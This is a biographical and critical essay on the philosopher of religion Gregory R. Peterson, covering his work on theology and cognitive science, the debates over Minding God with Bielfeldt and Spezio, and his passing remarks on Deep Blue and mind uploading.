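# Gregory R. Peterson: his career and his writing on theology, cognitive science and machine minds

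## Education, teaching posts and first articles on cognitive science

Gregory R. Peterson (born 1966) is an American philosopher of religion at South Dakota State University and the author of *Minding God: Theology and the Cognitive Sciences* (2003). According to an author biography on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's site, he has written or co-written more than fifty articles and book chapters. The early ones deal with religion and science, and the later ones mostly with moral and political philosophy. He now directs the university's Ethics Lab.

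Peterson earned a B.A. at the University of Minnesota in 1988, an M.A. at Luther Seminary in 1990 and a Ph.D. at the University of Denver in 1996, according to South Dakota State University's *Graduate Catalog 2016-2017* (2016), which doesn't list the subject of his doctorate. According to the author notes on his articles, he was an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Minnesota, Duluth, in June 1997. By December he was an assistant professor of religion at Thiel College in Greenville, Pennsylvania, and by June 2002 he was also codirector of the college's Global Institute. He was an associate professor at South Dakota State by 2004 and, according to the library database RelBib, Professor of Philosophy and Religion there by February 2012.

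Much of his early work appeared in *Zygon: Journal of Religion and Science*, one of the main academic journals on how religious claims and scientific findings bear on each other. Just before Peterson began to publish there, the theologian Ted Peters (1996) listed eight ways people relate the two in *Theology and Science*. They include scientism and the "two-language theory", which holds that science and religion are about different things and so cannot conflict. Peters himself was more interested in "hypothetical consonance", a search for places where the two might agree.

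Peterson wrote for the journal regularly and took part in its debates. In *Where Do We Go from Here?* he responded to a collection of essays on the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, and in *Theology: Reduction or Autonomy?* he argued that theology, if it is a genuine discipline, needs its own subject matter and norms. *Zygon* later ran a symposium on his own book, which he opened with *What Does Silicon Valley Have to Do with Jerusalem?*

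His interest in the mind goes back at least to 1996, the year of his doctorate. On 1 April he presented *The Evolution of Consciousness and the Theology of Nature* at a seminar in Chicago on the question "How Does One Begin to Think about Mind?" The version printed in 1999 is about the old habit of looking for one mental trait that humans have and animals lack. Theologians have usually identified this trait with the image of God.

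Peterson had begun to read cognitive science, the joint study of mind by neuroscience, psychology, linguistics, artificial intelligence and philosophy, which treats thinking as information processing. Two philosophical positions come up repeatedly in his writing about it. Dualism is the view that mind or soul is a different kind of thing from the body. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything with the right organisation could have it, whatever it is made of.

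### Can God have a mind without a brain?

In *Minds and Bodies*, published in *Zygon* in June 1997, Peterson asks what "the mind of God" can mean if minds arise from brains. Stephen Hawking had written that a complete theory of the physical universe would let us know "the mind of God", and the physicist Paul Davies had used the phrase as a book title. Peterson describes having a mind as perceiving and reasoning, pursuing goals, being conscious and being aware of oneself. As far as anyone knows, all this requires a brain, which the God of Western theism doesn't have.

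Dualism used to solve the problem. If a human being is an immaterial soul that moves a body, God can just as plausibly be an immaterial soul that moves the world. Peterson thinks this solution no longer works. Philosophers never explained how an immaterial thing moves a material one. Injuries to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions in the left half of the brain, damage language in specific and different ways. A blow to the head can also make a person unconscious, whereas a dualist might expect the soul to stay awake and lose only sight and hearing. He also cites the biblical scholar Oscar Cullmann, who argued in 1958 that the Bible treats body, soul and spirit as a unity. The traditional hope was for a resurrection of the dead, so a Christian can give up the idea of a naturally immortal soul and still believe in life after death.

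Peterson is much less sure what should replace dualism. Identity theory, in its first form, equated each type of mental event with a type of brain event. The computer seriously weakened that theory, because the same software can run on different hardware. The same observation supported functionalism, which Peterson takes to be the majority view. Emergentists hold that the mind is a real, higher-level product of the brain, with its own laws, and that it in turn affects the neurons. Roger Penrose looked to quantum mechanics to explain consciousness. Peterson finds something useful in each of these views and thinks none of them has explained consciousness, but he rejects the view that nobody ever will.

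This leaves a gap in the argument, because if no one knows how a brain produces consciousness, it is hard to be confident that only a brain, or something like one, could. The evidence from injuries concerns human minds, so a theist can accept all of it and still deny that it applies to God, as the British theologian and biochemist Arthur Peacocke did. Peacocke held that the human mind emerges from the brain but that God does not emerge from anything. He considered personal language about God inadequate but less misleading than impersonal language. Peterson objects that Peacocke keeps the analogy between the two minds while removing what makes the human one intelligible. He finds a similar problem in Pannenberg, who described God as an all-encompassing field of spirit but distinguished spirit from mind, leaving it unclear what in the field loves and intends.

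Peterson's own proposal borrows from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance. He allowed it for anything whose behaviour it helps to predict, and he set aside the question whether the thing "really" has beliefs. Peterson illustrates it with the chess match that Garry Kasparov had recently won against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov could not have calculated the electrons or traced the program, so he played as if the machine wanted to checkmate him. (Peterson counts the victory as a sign that the stance predicts well. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, so perhaps one shouldn't lean on the score.)

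Peterson then applies the stance to God. He proposes that theologians stop arguing from human minds to a divine one and treat God directly as an intentional system. On this view, the world contains a real pattern that makes most sense as purposeful and loving action, and "God" is the name of what acts. Peterson regards this as more literal than the traditional analogy, because the believer says that God is a rational and loving being rather than that God is *like* a rational and loving person.

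It is not obvious that Peterson can use Dennett's stance this way. Dennett justifies the stance by its success at prediction, and Peterson doesn't name anything that belief in God predicts. He says instead that it explains features of the believer's world and guides how the believer lives, which is a different sort of usefulness from predicting a chess move. The claim to be literal is also hard to reconcile with the agnosticism. If the stance leaves open whether God really loves anyone, then "God is loving" says less than most believers want it to. Peterson partly concedes this at the end, where he allows that the stance may be only an interim strategy "that ignores essential questions", and gives "Does God 'really' love us?" as one of them. The article does establish the narrower point that a theologian who gives up dualism for human beings needs to explain how God can think and intend,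 and that Peacocke and Pannenberg had not quite done so.

### The primer of December 1997

Six months later Peterson wrote a general introduction for the journal's "Teachers' File", *Cognitive Science: What One Needs to Know* (1997). He argued that most theologians were ignoring the field, with a few exceptions such as Peacocke, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay and the psychiatrist Eugene d'Aquili.

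Peterson dates cognitive science from a 1956 symposium on information theory. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a mathematical proof by computer there, Noam Chomsky introduced his transformational grammar, and George Miller gave evidence that short-term memory holds about seven items. Peterson calls cognitive science a paradigm that several disciplines share, and he adds the study of animal minds to the usual list of those disciplines. Unlike the behaviourists before them, cognitive scientists talk freely about inner states such as representations, plans, hopes and doubts. They try to explain all of these as information processing, which is reductive. But they cannot reduce information to the physics of any one material, because the same information can be held in neurons, chips or wheels and gears. Peterson finds this second point congenial.

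Peterson says theologians had stayed away from cognitive science partly because of the old hostility between the disciplines and the density of the technical literature. The deeper reason, he argues, is that since the nineteenth century many theologians had left the natural world to scientists and kept human subjectivity for themselves. This is close to what Peters called the two-language theory, and it works only as long as scientists leave subjectivity alone, which cognitive scientists don't. Peterson discusses five areas where he thinks the arrangement breaks down.

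Peterson begins with the unity of the self. Christians hold people responsible for past sins on the assumption that each is one continuous person, and the split-brain experiments challenge that assumption. To reduce severe epileptic seizures, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others then showed objects to the right hemisphere alone. (Peterson writes that the objects appeared before the left eye, but they appeared in the left half of the visual field, since each eye sends signals to both hemispheres.) The patients could not name what they had seen, because speech depends largely on the left hemisphere, yet they could find the object by touch with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. When the experimenters flashed the word "laugh" to the right hemisphere, a patient would laugh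 and, if asked why, make up a reason. One explained the laugh by saying "what a way to make a living!" about the researchers, who came to test the patients every month.

Peterson also discusses stroke patients who cannot move the left side of the body and insist that nothing is wrong. Dennett concluded from such cases that the unified self is a fiction produced by the brain's many small processes. Peterson doesn't accept this conclusion, noting that many split-brain patients reported nothing odd and that the cases allow other interpretations. He asks only that theologians rethink what they mean by a self, which seems about as much as the evidence supports. The split-brain patients had undergone drastic surgery, and even if the surgery divided the self, each patient may have had a single self before it.

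In discussing human uniqueness, Peterson writes only a few lines about artificial intelligence, which he considers too modest so far to be a threat, and then turns to apes. Research in the 1970s showed that chimpanzees can count, categorise and recognise sameness and difference. In the 1980s chimpanzees and bonobos learned to use hundreds of words in a specially designed symbol system, to make requests and to announce plans. They also understood at least several hundred words of spoken English, perhaps more than a thousand. Great apes recognise themselves in mirrors. Chimpanzees form alliances, make peace and return favours, and bonobo groups disapprove of males who force their attentions on females. Peterson concludes that humans are unique only in the relative sense that every species is.

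Peterson moves rather quickly from language to inner life, asking whether we can deny animals consciousness if we grant them some reason and language. We could, if we thought a trained ape's use of words requires less than it appears to. His weaker conclusion, that abilities lie on a continuum, is safer, and it is enough to undermine a theology that rests the image of God on a single trait.

In the pages on mind and body, Peterson repeats the June case against dualism with a new example. Many brains have a region specialised for recognising faces, which is hard to explain if an immaterial soul does the recognising. He argues that once emotion, language and reasoning are attributed to the brain, the soul's only remaining role is to be conscious, and several scientists were already trying to explain consciousness too.

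In discussing human nature, Peterson asks what becomes of free will and sin. He relies mainly on the work of the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a finger whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they decided to, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A characteristic change in that activity, the "readiness potential", began before the reported moment of decision. Peterson gives the interval as "300–500 microseconds". He must have meant milliseconds, the unit in which Libet measured, because no one could time a decision to within half a thousandth of a second. A gap of a third or half of a second is long enough to raise Peterson's question of when the decision is made and who makes it. He doesn't mention that Libet thought conscious will could still veto the movement in the last fraction of a second. Nor does he ask how far flexing a finger on a whim resembles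 the choices that theologians call sinful.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients are arguably better evidence on that point, because their defect affected deliberation itself. They had frontal lobe damage, and could set out the pros and cons of every option and still fail to choose one, even when the choice was a date for their next appointment. Peterson also mentions Prozac and a Dutch family with an apparent inherited disposition to violence. He asks whether Luther was right that people are free only to sin, but doesn't try to answer.

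The last area is the mind of God, where Peterson reuses several sentences from his June article almost word for word. But he leaves Dennett's stance out of this part and ends by asking in what sense anyone can speak of God's mind if a mind needs a brain. He may have done this out of tact, since this was a teaching text. As a result, of his two articles that year, the one written for the wider audience presents the problem without his solution.

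### Religious experience and the brain

*God on the brain* (Peterson, 1999), published in the magazine *The Christian Century* in January 1999, reviewed *The Humanizing Brain* by James Ashbrook, a pastoral theologian, and Carol Rausch Albright, then executive editor of *Zygon*. They held that the brain's structure can tell us about God's nature, because the brain and the universe are both orderly and purposeful, and order comes from God. They also held that people tend to put a face on whatever they meet, and so understand ultimate reality best in personal terms.

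Peterson liked the book as an introduction but found the justification for its central claim "rather weak". He thought Ashbrook and Albright used neurobiology more to evoke truths about God than to discover them. For example, they borrowed Paul MacLean's division of the brain into reptilian, mammalian and newer layers, and matched the territorial reptile brain with the jealous God of the Old Testament. Neuroscientists already knew that the layers don't divide their work so neatly, and Peterson credits the two with treating the scheme as an aid to thought. He doesn't dismiss their argument about faces, and points out that small children think a ball rolls because it wants to. But a disposition to see persons everywhere is awkward support for theism, because it would operate the same way if nobody were there.

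The review opens with newspaper stories about a "God-spot" in the brain, and Peterson returned to them in *Mysterium Tremendum* (2002), an article adapted from the fifth chapter of *Minding God*. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had compared very religious patients with temporal-lobe epilepsy, very religious people without it, and people who were neither. He showed them words and pictures and measured the electrical response of their skin, a sign of emotional arousal. The epileptic patients reacted less than normal to sexual and violent material and more than normal to religious material. The religious people without epilepsy showed no such increase, so Peterson infers that the effect is a symptom of the illness, not a measure of devotion. He also stresses that the sample size was only two.

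He takes more interest in d'Aquili and the physician Andrew Newberg, who offered a theory as well as brain scans. They proposed that ritual and meditation can cut off input to parts of the parietal lobes that handle orientation in space. In their theory, losing this input on the right side erases spatial distinctions and creates a sense of wholeness, and losing it on the left removes the boundary between self and other. To test this, they waited until eight experienced Tibetan Buddhist meditators had reached an advanced stage of meditation, injected them with a radioactive compound that marks blood flow, and scanned them twenty minutes later. Activity in the left parietal lobe had fallen. Scans of Franciscan nuns at prayer showed something similar, along with increased activity in language areas. Peterson objects that without a control group, nobody can say whether that pattern is specific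 to prayer.

In the article, Peterson first disputes a theory from the humanities. Wayne Proudfoot and Stephen Katz had argued that religious experiences get all their content from culture, which, they said, is why Buddhist monks do not see the Virgin Mary. Peterson responds with an older study of twenty-three Zen disciples. Their brain waves changed in stages as they meditated, and only those with more than twenty years of practice reached the slow theta waves of the last stage. Their master could tell each disciple's stage without looking at the recordings. Peterson argues that if the experiences were purely cultural, the state of the brain should not matter.

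In Proudfoot's defense, I think that is too hasty. Twenty years in a monastery is clearly a cultural influence, and it would be strange if it left no trace in the brain.

Peterson himself grants part of this. He holds that long practice produces new bodily states, which in turn open new cultural possibilities. So the study counts against the idea that religious experience is only a way of talking, but it does not rule out a subtler version of the cultural theory.

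Peterson argues more convincingly against the opposite mistake, which is to infer that an experience must be an illusion because it has a brain state behind it. Every experience has a brain state behind it, including the experience of reading a scan, so the argument would make all of them delusions. But this gives believers very little support. Meditators can treat their insight as something they reach from within, whereas Christians have usually claimed that God causes the experience, and a scan does not show divine causes. Peacocke had suggested that God might act directly on the relevant areas of the brain. Peterson replies that someone could then, in principle, imitate God's voice by stimulating the same areas, and the psychologist Michael Persinger already claimed to induce religious experiences with magnetic pulses. Peterson is somewhat sceptical of Persinger's claim but still accepts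 that we cannot be sure such an experience is divine.

Peterson concludes that religious experiences are real and have some biological basis, but are not "completely self-interpreting". Neuroscientists can show that something happened in the person who prays, but one needs a wider theological framework to say what it was an experience of. Peterson follows William James in judging an experience by its effects on the life of the person who had it, and the framework is also needed to decide which effects are good.

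## Minding God and the debate with its critics

Fortress Press published *Minding God* in its series Theology and the Sciences. The copyright year is 2003, though Bookwire's trade listing dates the paperback to November 2002. In the adapted introduction that opened the *Zygon* symposium, Peterson defines theology broadly, as the inquiry into the meaning and purpose of life. By this definition, anyone who offers a worldview to live by is in effect doing theology, and he finds modern examples among the followers of Marx and Nietzsche.

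The purpose of human life depends partly on what human beings are, so theologians need a theological anthropology, an account of human nature that covers the soul, freedom, sin and the image of God. They also need a soteriology, an account of what people need to be saved from and how. Cognitive scientists study human beings too, so Peterson thinks theologians have to take notice of their work. They have to consider the research on apes when they call humans unique, and the evidence that ties thought to emotion and the body when they promise to transform people. He calls the science a "lens" that can clarify a doctrine and limit the plausible options, but theologians still have to choose among those that remain.

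Peterson mainly has scientific theologies in mind. In these, "God" names a particular being or reality, and the doctrines are fairly literal explanations. In what he calls poetic theologies, writers instead use symbol and metaphor to open up new experiences. Scientific theologians make the most specific claims, so they have the most to lose if those claims turn out wrong.

According to Paul Lewis's 2005 review in the journal *Tradition & Discovery*, *Minding God* has nine chapters in four parts. After two introductory chapters, Peterson spends three on the person. He reaches much the same conclusions about the soul and religious experience as in his articles, and he concludes that whatever freedom people have is rooted in the brain. The next two chapters are about human uniqueness and original sin, and the last two are about God and the future. Peterson says that calling God a person stretches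 language a long way. He also says that scientists can tell us little about how the universe will end, so people have to live by hope.

The chapter on original sin has the clearest example of Peterson using science as a lens on theology. Augustine taught that human beings fell from an original perfection, whereas Irenaeus, two centuries earlier, thought they began unfinished. Peterson argues that evolutionary science favours Irenaeus, so he uses it to choose between two positions already in the Christian tradition.

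Lewis found the book clear and suitably modest, but he complained that its dialogue between theology and science is one-sided, since Peterson rarely criticises the sciences on theological grounds. Peterson had by then offered one counterexample, his resistance to functionalism. But his stated worry is that functionalism may not explain consciousness, and many atheists share it, so it is hard to see this as theology correcting science.

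### The chapter on freedom

Peterson reprinted the fourth chapter in the symposium with slight changes. *Do Split Brains Listen to Prozac?* (Peterson, 2004) begins with the quarrel between Erasmus and Luther. In 1524 Erasmus asked how God could justly judge people who are unable to choose the good. Luther answered that if people could do good without grace, Christ had died for nothing. Peterson thinks they were partly talking past each other. Erasmus's attack concerned metaphysical freedom, which is whether a person's decisions come from that person or from forces outside their control. Luther cared more about soteriological freedom, the release from sin and evil into a new state of being.

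Either kind of freedom requires a self, and Peterson argues that the brain constructs the self out of many processes. Besides the split-brain patients, he discusses H. M., who lost the ability to form new memories of events when surgeons removed brain tissue to stop his seizures. Whenever H. M. asked about his uncle, the uncle's death was news to him, and he grieved again. He could still learn physical skills, but he did not remember learning them. Peterson asks whether H. M. learned these skills or only his body did. He suggests that the self is more like a surfer than a ship's captain, but he finds fault with this image too, because a surfer is separate from the sea.

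He also argues that people have little direct control over their emotions. When a student in his class claims to be completely free, he sometimes orders the student to fall in love. Emotions matter for freedom because people need them to make decisions. Damasio and his colleagues had people draw cards from four decks that paid out or took away play money. Some decks were better on average than others. Healthy players soon learned to prefer the better decks, and changes in their skin showed that they had developed an emotional response to the worst ones. Patients with prefrontal damage, who had normal scores on intelligence tests, reacted to each win or loss but never developed the learned response, and they quickly ran up debts.

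Prozac raises a similar question about personality. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer had described patients who lost their lifelong shyness on the drug and felt "better than well". Peterson doesn't think a pill would have resolved Augustine's spiritual crisis. But he concludes that if conversion changes a person, it must also change their biology, and that an adequate theology of salvation has to include the brain.

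Peterson thinks it is a mistake to ask whether our brains decide for us, because that treats "my brain" and "I" as two things, one of which controls the other. By the same reasoning, a follower of Descartes could complain that he isn't free because his soul makes all his decisions. As the philosopher Owen Flanagan had pointed out, Libet's experiment also doesn't show that consciousness does nothing, because the volunteers were presumably conscious when they listened to the instructions and agreed to take part.

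This is a good answer to anyone who thinks of the brain as an outside force, but it doesn't address whether the brain, given its structure and history, could have done anything else. Peterson partly admits this, saying that his account "may not get us fully to a metaphysical freedom" but is consistent with one, and that scientists can't be expected to offer more. He calls human beings "constrained to be free". Specific brain structures let people recognise faces, speak and empathise, so the same biology that limits them also lets them do things an iguana can't.

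### Bielfeldt's three questions

Dennis Bielfeldt was a full professor in the same subject and at the same university as Peterson, who was an associate professor. In *Three Questions about Minding God*, Bielfeldt (2004) praised the book as an introduction and asked what theologians gain from it.

Bielfeldt wanted to know whether Peterson is a realist, someone who holds that theological statements are true or false because of facts outside our concepts and conventions. The image of a lens suggests that Peterson is, since a lens shows what is already there. But Peterson defines theology by meaning and purpose, and Bielfeldt thinks these depend on our attitudes towards the facts. A doctrine can give meaning to someone's life and still be false. If doctrines are instead true because they are useful or because they cohere with our other beliefs, then "instead of a lens we have a hammer," and the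 truth about God may change whenever the science does.

In *Minding Minding God*, Peterson (2004) answers that he is a realist. He says a true claim corresponds to reality, but nobody can check the correspondence directly, so we have to judge a claim by its fit with the data, coherence, scope, fertility and parsimony. He thinks we do learn something about reality from these tests, because it would be surprising if every useful belief were a useful fiction. Christians who act on the promise of resurrection do so because they judge it to be true. He also denies that meaning is merely subjective. People can be mistaken about what gives life meaning, just as, for the theologian Paul Tillich, they can give their ultimate concern to something that isn't ultimate.

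Peterson makes his own beliefs clear, but he says much less about Bielfeldt's other question, which was what could make a theological statement false. He thinks theologians should draw much of their knowledge from experience, and it is easy to see how they could do so for claims about human beings. But he gives no example of an experience that would count against a claim about God.

Bielfeldt next asked what cognitive science in particular adds. He defines it by three features: the mind works with representations, it processes them by computation, and some kind of hardware does the processing. Theologians had not needed any of this to give up the separable soul. Materialists who simply equated mind and brain could have told them there was no such soul, and behaviourists could have challenged human uniqueness. Bielfeldt also doubted that mental health and cooperation are matters of soteriology,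 and he noted that Peterson leaves out the Trinity, the atonement and the sacraments. He suspected the argument was circular, because Peterson defines theology by meaning, picks an interpretation of cognitive science on which human life has more meaning than the behaviourists allowed, and concludes that the two are related.

Peterson replies that the cognitive sciences give a relatively unified account of human nature, which a theological anthropology has to address. On soteriology, he asks, "What, after all, is one being saved from?" Augustine broke with Pelagius over human freedom and perfectibility, so such questions are already part of theology. Peterson says that some of the doctrines Bielfeldt found missing do come up in the book, and that he left out others, such as the Trinity, partly for lack of space.

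Peterson is right that a theory of salvation needs some account of the people who need saving, and this greatly weakens the charge of circularity. He doesn't explain what theologians gain from representation and computation, and doing so would be awkward because he resists functionalism, the philosophy closest to Bielfeldt's definition. In practice the book relies on particular findings, such as those on H. M., the card players and the apes. No materialist could have reached these findings by reasoning alone, and they would have made a better answer than the general one he gave.

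Bielfeldt's last question was whether cognitive science contributes anything positive to an understanding of how God acts. He sets out a dilemma about God's mind:

1. Cognitive scientists understand a mind as information processing that a physical system carries out.
2. If God's mind processes information, the system that does it is wholly physical, wholly non-physical, or a mixture.
3. A mixture doesn't help, because part of God's mind would still have no body, and an opponent of dualism must object to that part.
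4. If the system is physical, its physical states determine what God thinks. God then depends on matter and is no longer the reality that determines everything else.
5. If the system is non-physical, God is an immaterial mind alongside a material universe, which is the dualism Peterson rejects.

In the book, Peterson avoids making God depend on matter. He says human personhood is so tied to biology and society that studying ourselves mostly shows "how unlike us God is". To call God a person, he says, is to reach "the boundary of language". Bielfeldt answers that this brings back dualism and leaves theologians worse off than traditional dualists, because they could at least form some idea of a divine mind, while Peterson keeps the word "person" and cannot explain how it applies to God. Peterson had made nearly the same complaint about Peacocke in 1997.

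The dilemma holds only if God's mind processes information, which Bielfeldt himself doubts. He says that surely no algorithm rules God's mind, and that processing takes time, whereas classical theologians believed that God has a single eternal thought. A theologian who denies that God's mind processes information escapes the dilemma but must admit that cognitive science provides no model of God's mind, which was Bielfeldt's larger point.

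Peterson replies that faulting the book for saying too little about divine action is like faulting a history of the Middle Ages for leaving out the American Civil War. He adds that Christians have never relied only on the comparison with human persons. The Bible also describes God as *logos*, or wisdom, and Aquinas used a theory of analogy to limit how literally anyone should take personal language. The idea of God as "a soul writ large" had never satisfied Peterson, who thinks a creator differs in kind from creatures. He still affirms that God is a person, but he concedes that "there is more work to be done" and hesitates to say what part cognitive science will play in it. Oddly, he doesn't mention the intentional stance, which he had proposed seven years earlier for exactly this problem.

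### Spezio on choice

Michael Spezio, a postdoctoral researcher in psychology at the California Institute of Technology and an ordained Presbyterian minister, wrote almost entirely about freedom. Spezio (2004), in *Freedom in the Body*, classifies Peterson's position as compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine their actions. His evidence includes a sentence from the book in which the structure of the brain "determines the kind of freedom we have". (In the *Zygon* version the verb is "enables". If Spezio copied the sentence correctly, someone softened it.)

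Spezio objects to compatibilism on theological grounds. Most Christian accounts of responsibility, and of why God permits evil, depend on real choices, and he doesn't think a decision fixed by earlier causes is a real choice. Some compatibilists say that an agent is responsible if the universe would have turned out significantly different without her. Their opponents reply that a volcano also meets this condition, but isn't responsible for what it does.

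Spezio also argues that a physicalist has no alternative to compatibilism. Physicalism is the view that everything real is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Spezio relies on the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argues roughly that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a mental state that is more than a physical state has nothing left to cause. So a decision either is a brain event, with the causes that brain events have, or makes no difference to what the body does. Peterson had hoped that a mind that emerges from the brain could be real and effective in its own right, but according to Spezio, a physicalist can't hold this view.

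Spezio sides with Peterson in rejecting a solution based on quantum physics. The philosopher Robert Kane had suggested that when people are torn, like a businesswoman late for a meeting who sees a mugging, chaotic processes in the brain amplify quantum indeterminacy. But quantum effects in the brain disappear within about 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, which seems too short a time for anyone to deliberate. A single nerve impulse lasts some ten billion times longer.

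Spezio seems to misread Peterson in one part of his charge, though Peterson doesn't correct him. Spezio calls the position "eschatologically limited" compatibilism because he takes Peterson to hope that God will one day end determinism. But in the passages Spezio quotes, Peterson hopes for "freedom from sin and the evils of this world". That is soteriological freedom, which Peterson had distinguished from metaphysical freedom, and it doesn't require determinism to end.

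Peterson instead accepts both labels, physicalist and compatibilist, and says what he means by them. He argues that if "physical" means whatever physicists discover, physicalism excludes almost nothing. If physicists discovered Leibniz's monads tomorrow, physicalists would have to believe in them. If "physical" means what physicists have discovered so far, physicalism assumes that they have nothing left to discover, although they still can't reconcile relativity with quantum mechanics or say what dark matter is. (Philosophers call this Hempel's dilemma.) Peterson calls the view that relies on present-day physics "shallow" physicalism and attributes it to Nancey Murphy and other "nonreductive" physicalists, who hold that higher-level things such as minds are real but made entirely of physical things.

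His alternative is deep physicalism, which he defines by three commitments. Deep physicalists look for scientific explanations, broadly understood, and don't put the mind off limits as dualists tend to. They respect stubborn data, so they won't force something as puzzling as consciousness into existing categories. They also expect that scientists still have important principles to discover. Philip Hefner called this an "intriguing idea" in the issue's editorial, *Struggling over Nature* (2004).

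Kim's argument assumes that physical causes are sufficient. Peterson can reply that if scientists don't yet know all the principles at work in the brain, it is too early to say that the conscious mind has no causal role. But this reply only postpones the problem, since one can ask Kim's question again about any new principle. Peterson grants that a complete understanding of the physical world, the mind and the brain would, by definition, give an exhaustive answer. He adds only that nobody can tell in advance whether that answer would be reductive or deterministic.

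Peterson takes up the old problem that an action isn't metaphysically free if earlier events fully determine it, but is no freer if it is random, or partly determined and partly random. Metaphysical freedom would have to be something else, and "we have no idea what this something else is". He therefore starts from empirical freedom, the ordinary experience of doing something because one has decided to. He claims that biology limits what people can do, that it also enables them to do it, and that their experience of causing their own actions is accurate. To those who think the limits refute the experience, he replies that being constrained is different from being determined. For example, he has no wings, but he can still fly in an airplane.

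The distinction between a constraint and a sufficient cause is sound, but it doesn't answer Spezio's objection. A constraint removes some options and leaves others, while a sufficient cause leaves only one. Spezio asked whether a person with a given brain in a given state could have decided otherwise. He didn't object to constraints, and even adopted the phrase "constrained to be free".

Peterson's answer is unclear because he describes empirical freedom in two ways and doesn't say which he means to defend. He first says it is the sense that the conscious self plays a causal role "not fully determined by antecedent events". When he then claims that this sense is accurate, he describes it only as the sense that "the cause of my actions is me". Any compatibilist can agree that I am the cause of my actions. But if earlier events don't fully determine what I do, then determinism is false, and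 Peterson is defending something very like the metaphysical freedom he had set aside.

Spezio proposes asking for less coherence. He thinks Peterson gave up too much to agree with the science, and points out that chemists use two different theories of acids without trouble. Drawing on William James, he distinguishes the perspectives of "I", "You" and "She/He". He assigns causal explanation to the She/He perspective of the laboratory and sees no reason to give it priority over the experience of choosing. He finds a theological precedent in Karl Barth. Peterson replies that coherence is only one of his tests for truth, and warns against using several perspectives as an excuse to stop looking for coherence.

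The warning is fair. Two theories of acids can coexist because they define "acid" differently, but "earlier causes determined this decision" and "nothing determined it" are claims about the same decision. A person who thinks freedom and determinism are incompatible can't accept both.

Peterson ended his reply by conceding, "I have not answered sufficiently." He took up physicalism again a year later in *Dancing with Karl Peters*, a discussion of a book by the religious naturalist Karl Peters. There Peterson (2005) cites Kim and lists free will among the difficulties for nonreductive physicalism. He again prefers "open system emergence", his name in *Minding God* for the view that minds arise from lower levels which we can't yet fully describe. He admits that this view makes the line between naturalists and their opponents less clear. The same is true of deep physicalism, since a dualist could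 also expect scientists to discover important new principles of the mind.

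## What he wrote about computers and machine minds

Peterson wrote about computers mostly in passing, usually to make a point about human beings or God. His main remarks are in his two 1997 articles, the opening chapter of *Minding God* and his 2004 reply to Bielfeldt and Spezio. The most famous artificial intelligence in those years was a chess computer.

### Artificial intelligence in 1997

In the December 1997 primer, Peterson describes early success in artificial intelligence followed by disappointment. Programmers soon had computers proving theorems, playing checkers and imitating conversation on limited subjects. Peterson calls the checkers play "undefeatable", but researchers didn't produce an unbeatable program until 2007. The founders of the field wanted a thinking machine, and that goal seemed more and more distant. Programs got better at chess and medical diagnosis, but everyday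 knowledge remained surprisingly hard to program. Peterson's examples are knowing how to order a meal in a restaurant and telling from context whether "blue" means a colour or a mood.

He did notice neural networks, the method that would later change this. They acquire information through experience, so programmers don't have to enter it by hand. Peterson reports that neural networks and parallel processing had revived researchers' enthusiasm since the 1980s by solving problems that older methods could not, but he doesn't predict what they might eventually achieve.

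Peterson wrote that the computers and robots of the day didn't seem "even remotely capable" of the things people regard as distinctively human. He suggested treating artificial intelligence as "a continuous thought experiment for theologians and philosophers", one that pushes them to say more exactly what a human being is. He thought animals were the stronger challenge to human uniqueness. That was a sensible ranking in 1997, since a theologian could reply that the clever machine in the thought experiment, unlike a chimpanzee, didn't exist.

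The primer ends with a section called "The Organic Machine?", in which Peterson writes, "We are organisms. We are also machines." He is answering the fear that scientists who study the mind as a mechanism will make people seem cold and impersonal. He thinks the old opposition between organism and machine no longer fully holds, because biologists talk about neural circuitry, computer scientists talk about viruses, and some of the cells in our bodies form machinery that produces conscious selves. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence, since a computer virus isn't alive just because programmers gave it that name. The point about cells is better. If people are conscious machines, then being a machine can't be what prevents a computer from having a mind.

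### Deep Blue and the story of human decline

*Minding God* opens with the game that Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1996. Peterson recalls that the press portrayed Kasparov as defending the dignity of the human species, like a modern John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

Peterson then reports how people consoled themselves with the thought that Deep Blue was "at best, an idiot savant" that examined millions of positions per second and could do nothing else. It couldn't see the board or move the pieces, let alone read a good book. He is summarising what the experts said, not giving his own view, when he writes "Computers, unlike humans, do not have minds." He adds that many of their observations are accurate, without saying which, and that people's need to make them shows how fragile the human ego is.

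He also tells, with some relish, a gloomier story that he doesn't believe. In this story, scientists have steadily reduced the importance of human beings. Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin made us an accident of natural selection, and Deep Blue showed that even our minds are nothing special. We are "somewhat clunky calculators" in a universe where nothing matters. Peterson prefers a story in which the sciences redefine human significance without removing it, people are "rich, social beings", and the mind can't be reduced to its parts.

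His preferred story has a practical advantage, because it doesn't depend on computers staying bad at things. Someone who based human dignity on chess had to find another basis after Deep Blue's win in 1997, and may have to do so again. People still have bodies and social lives when a program beats them at a game. Peterson doesn't really argue for the story in this chapter, though, and Deep Blue is poor evidence either way because, as he says, chess is not a very interesting indicator of what makes us human. He also calls the desktop computer an inadequate metaphor for the mind, because cognitive scientists had come to see the emotions, the body and the environment as part of thinking.

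### Uploaded minds as a kind of salvation

In the same chapter, Peterson comments on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a procedure for copying the information in a person's neurons into a computer. Kurzweil expected something similar in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The computer scientist Herzfeld (2005), in *Terminator or Super Mario*, quotes Kurzweil's prediction that "we will be software, not hardware". People would move to a better computer from time to time, and they could live forever if they were careful to make backups.

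Peterson sees a "soteriological streak" in these books. Kurzweil and Moravec tell people that they need to be saved from biological death and how technology will save them. The result is "a kind of future technological paradise". He finds the same tendency in popular psychology, and mentions Daniel Goleman's *Emotional Intelligence* as an example of cognitive science's influence on the self-help market.

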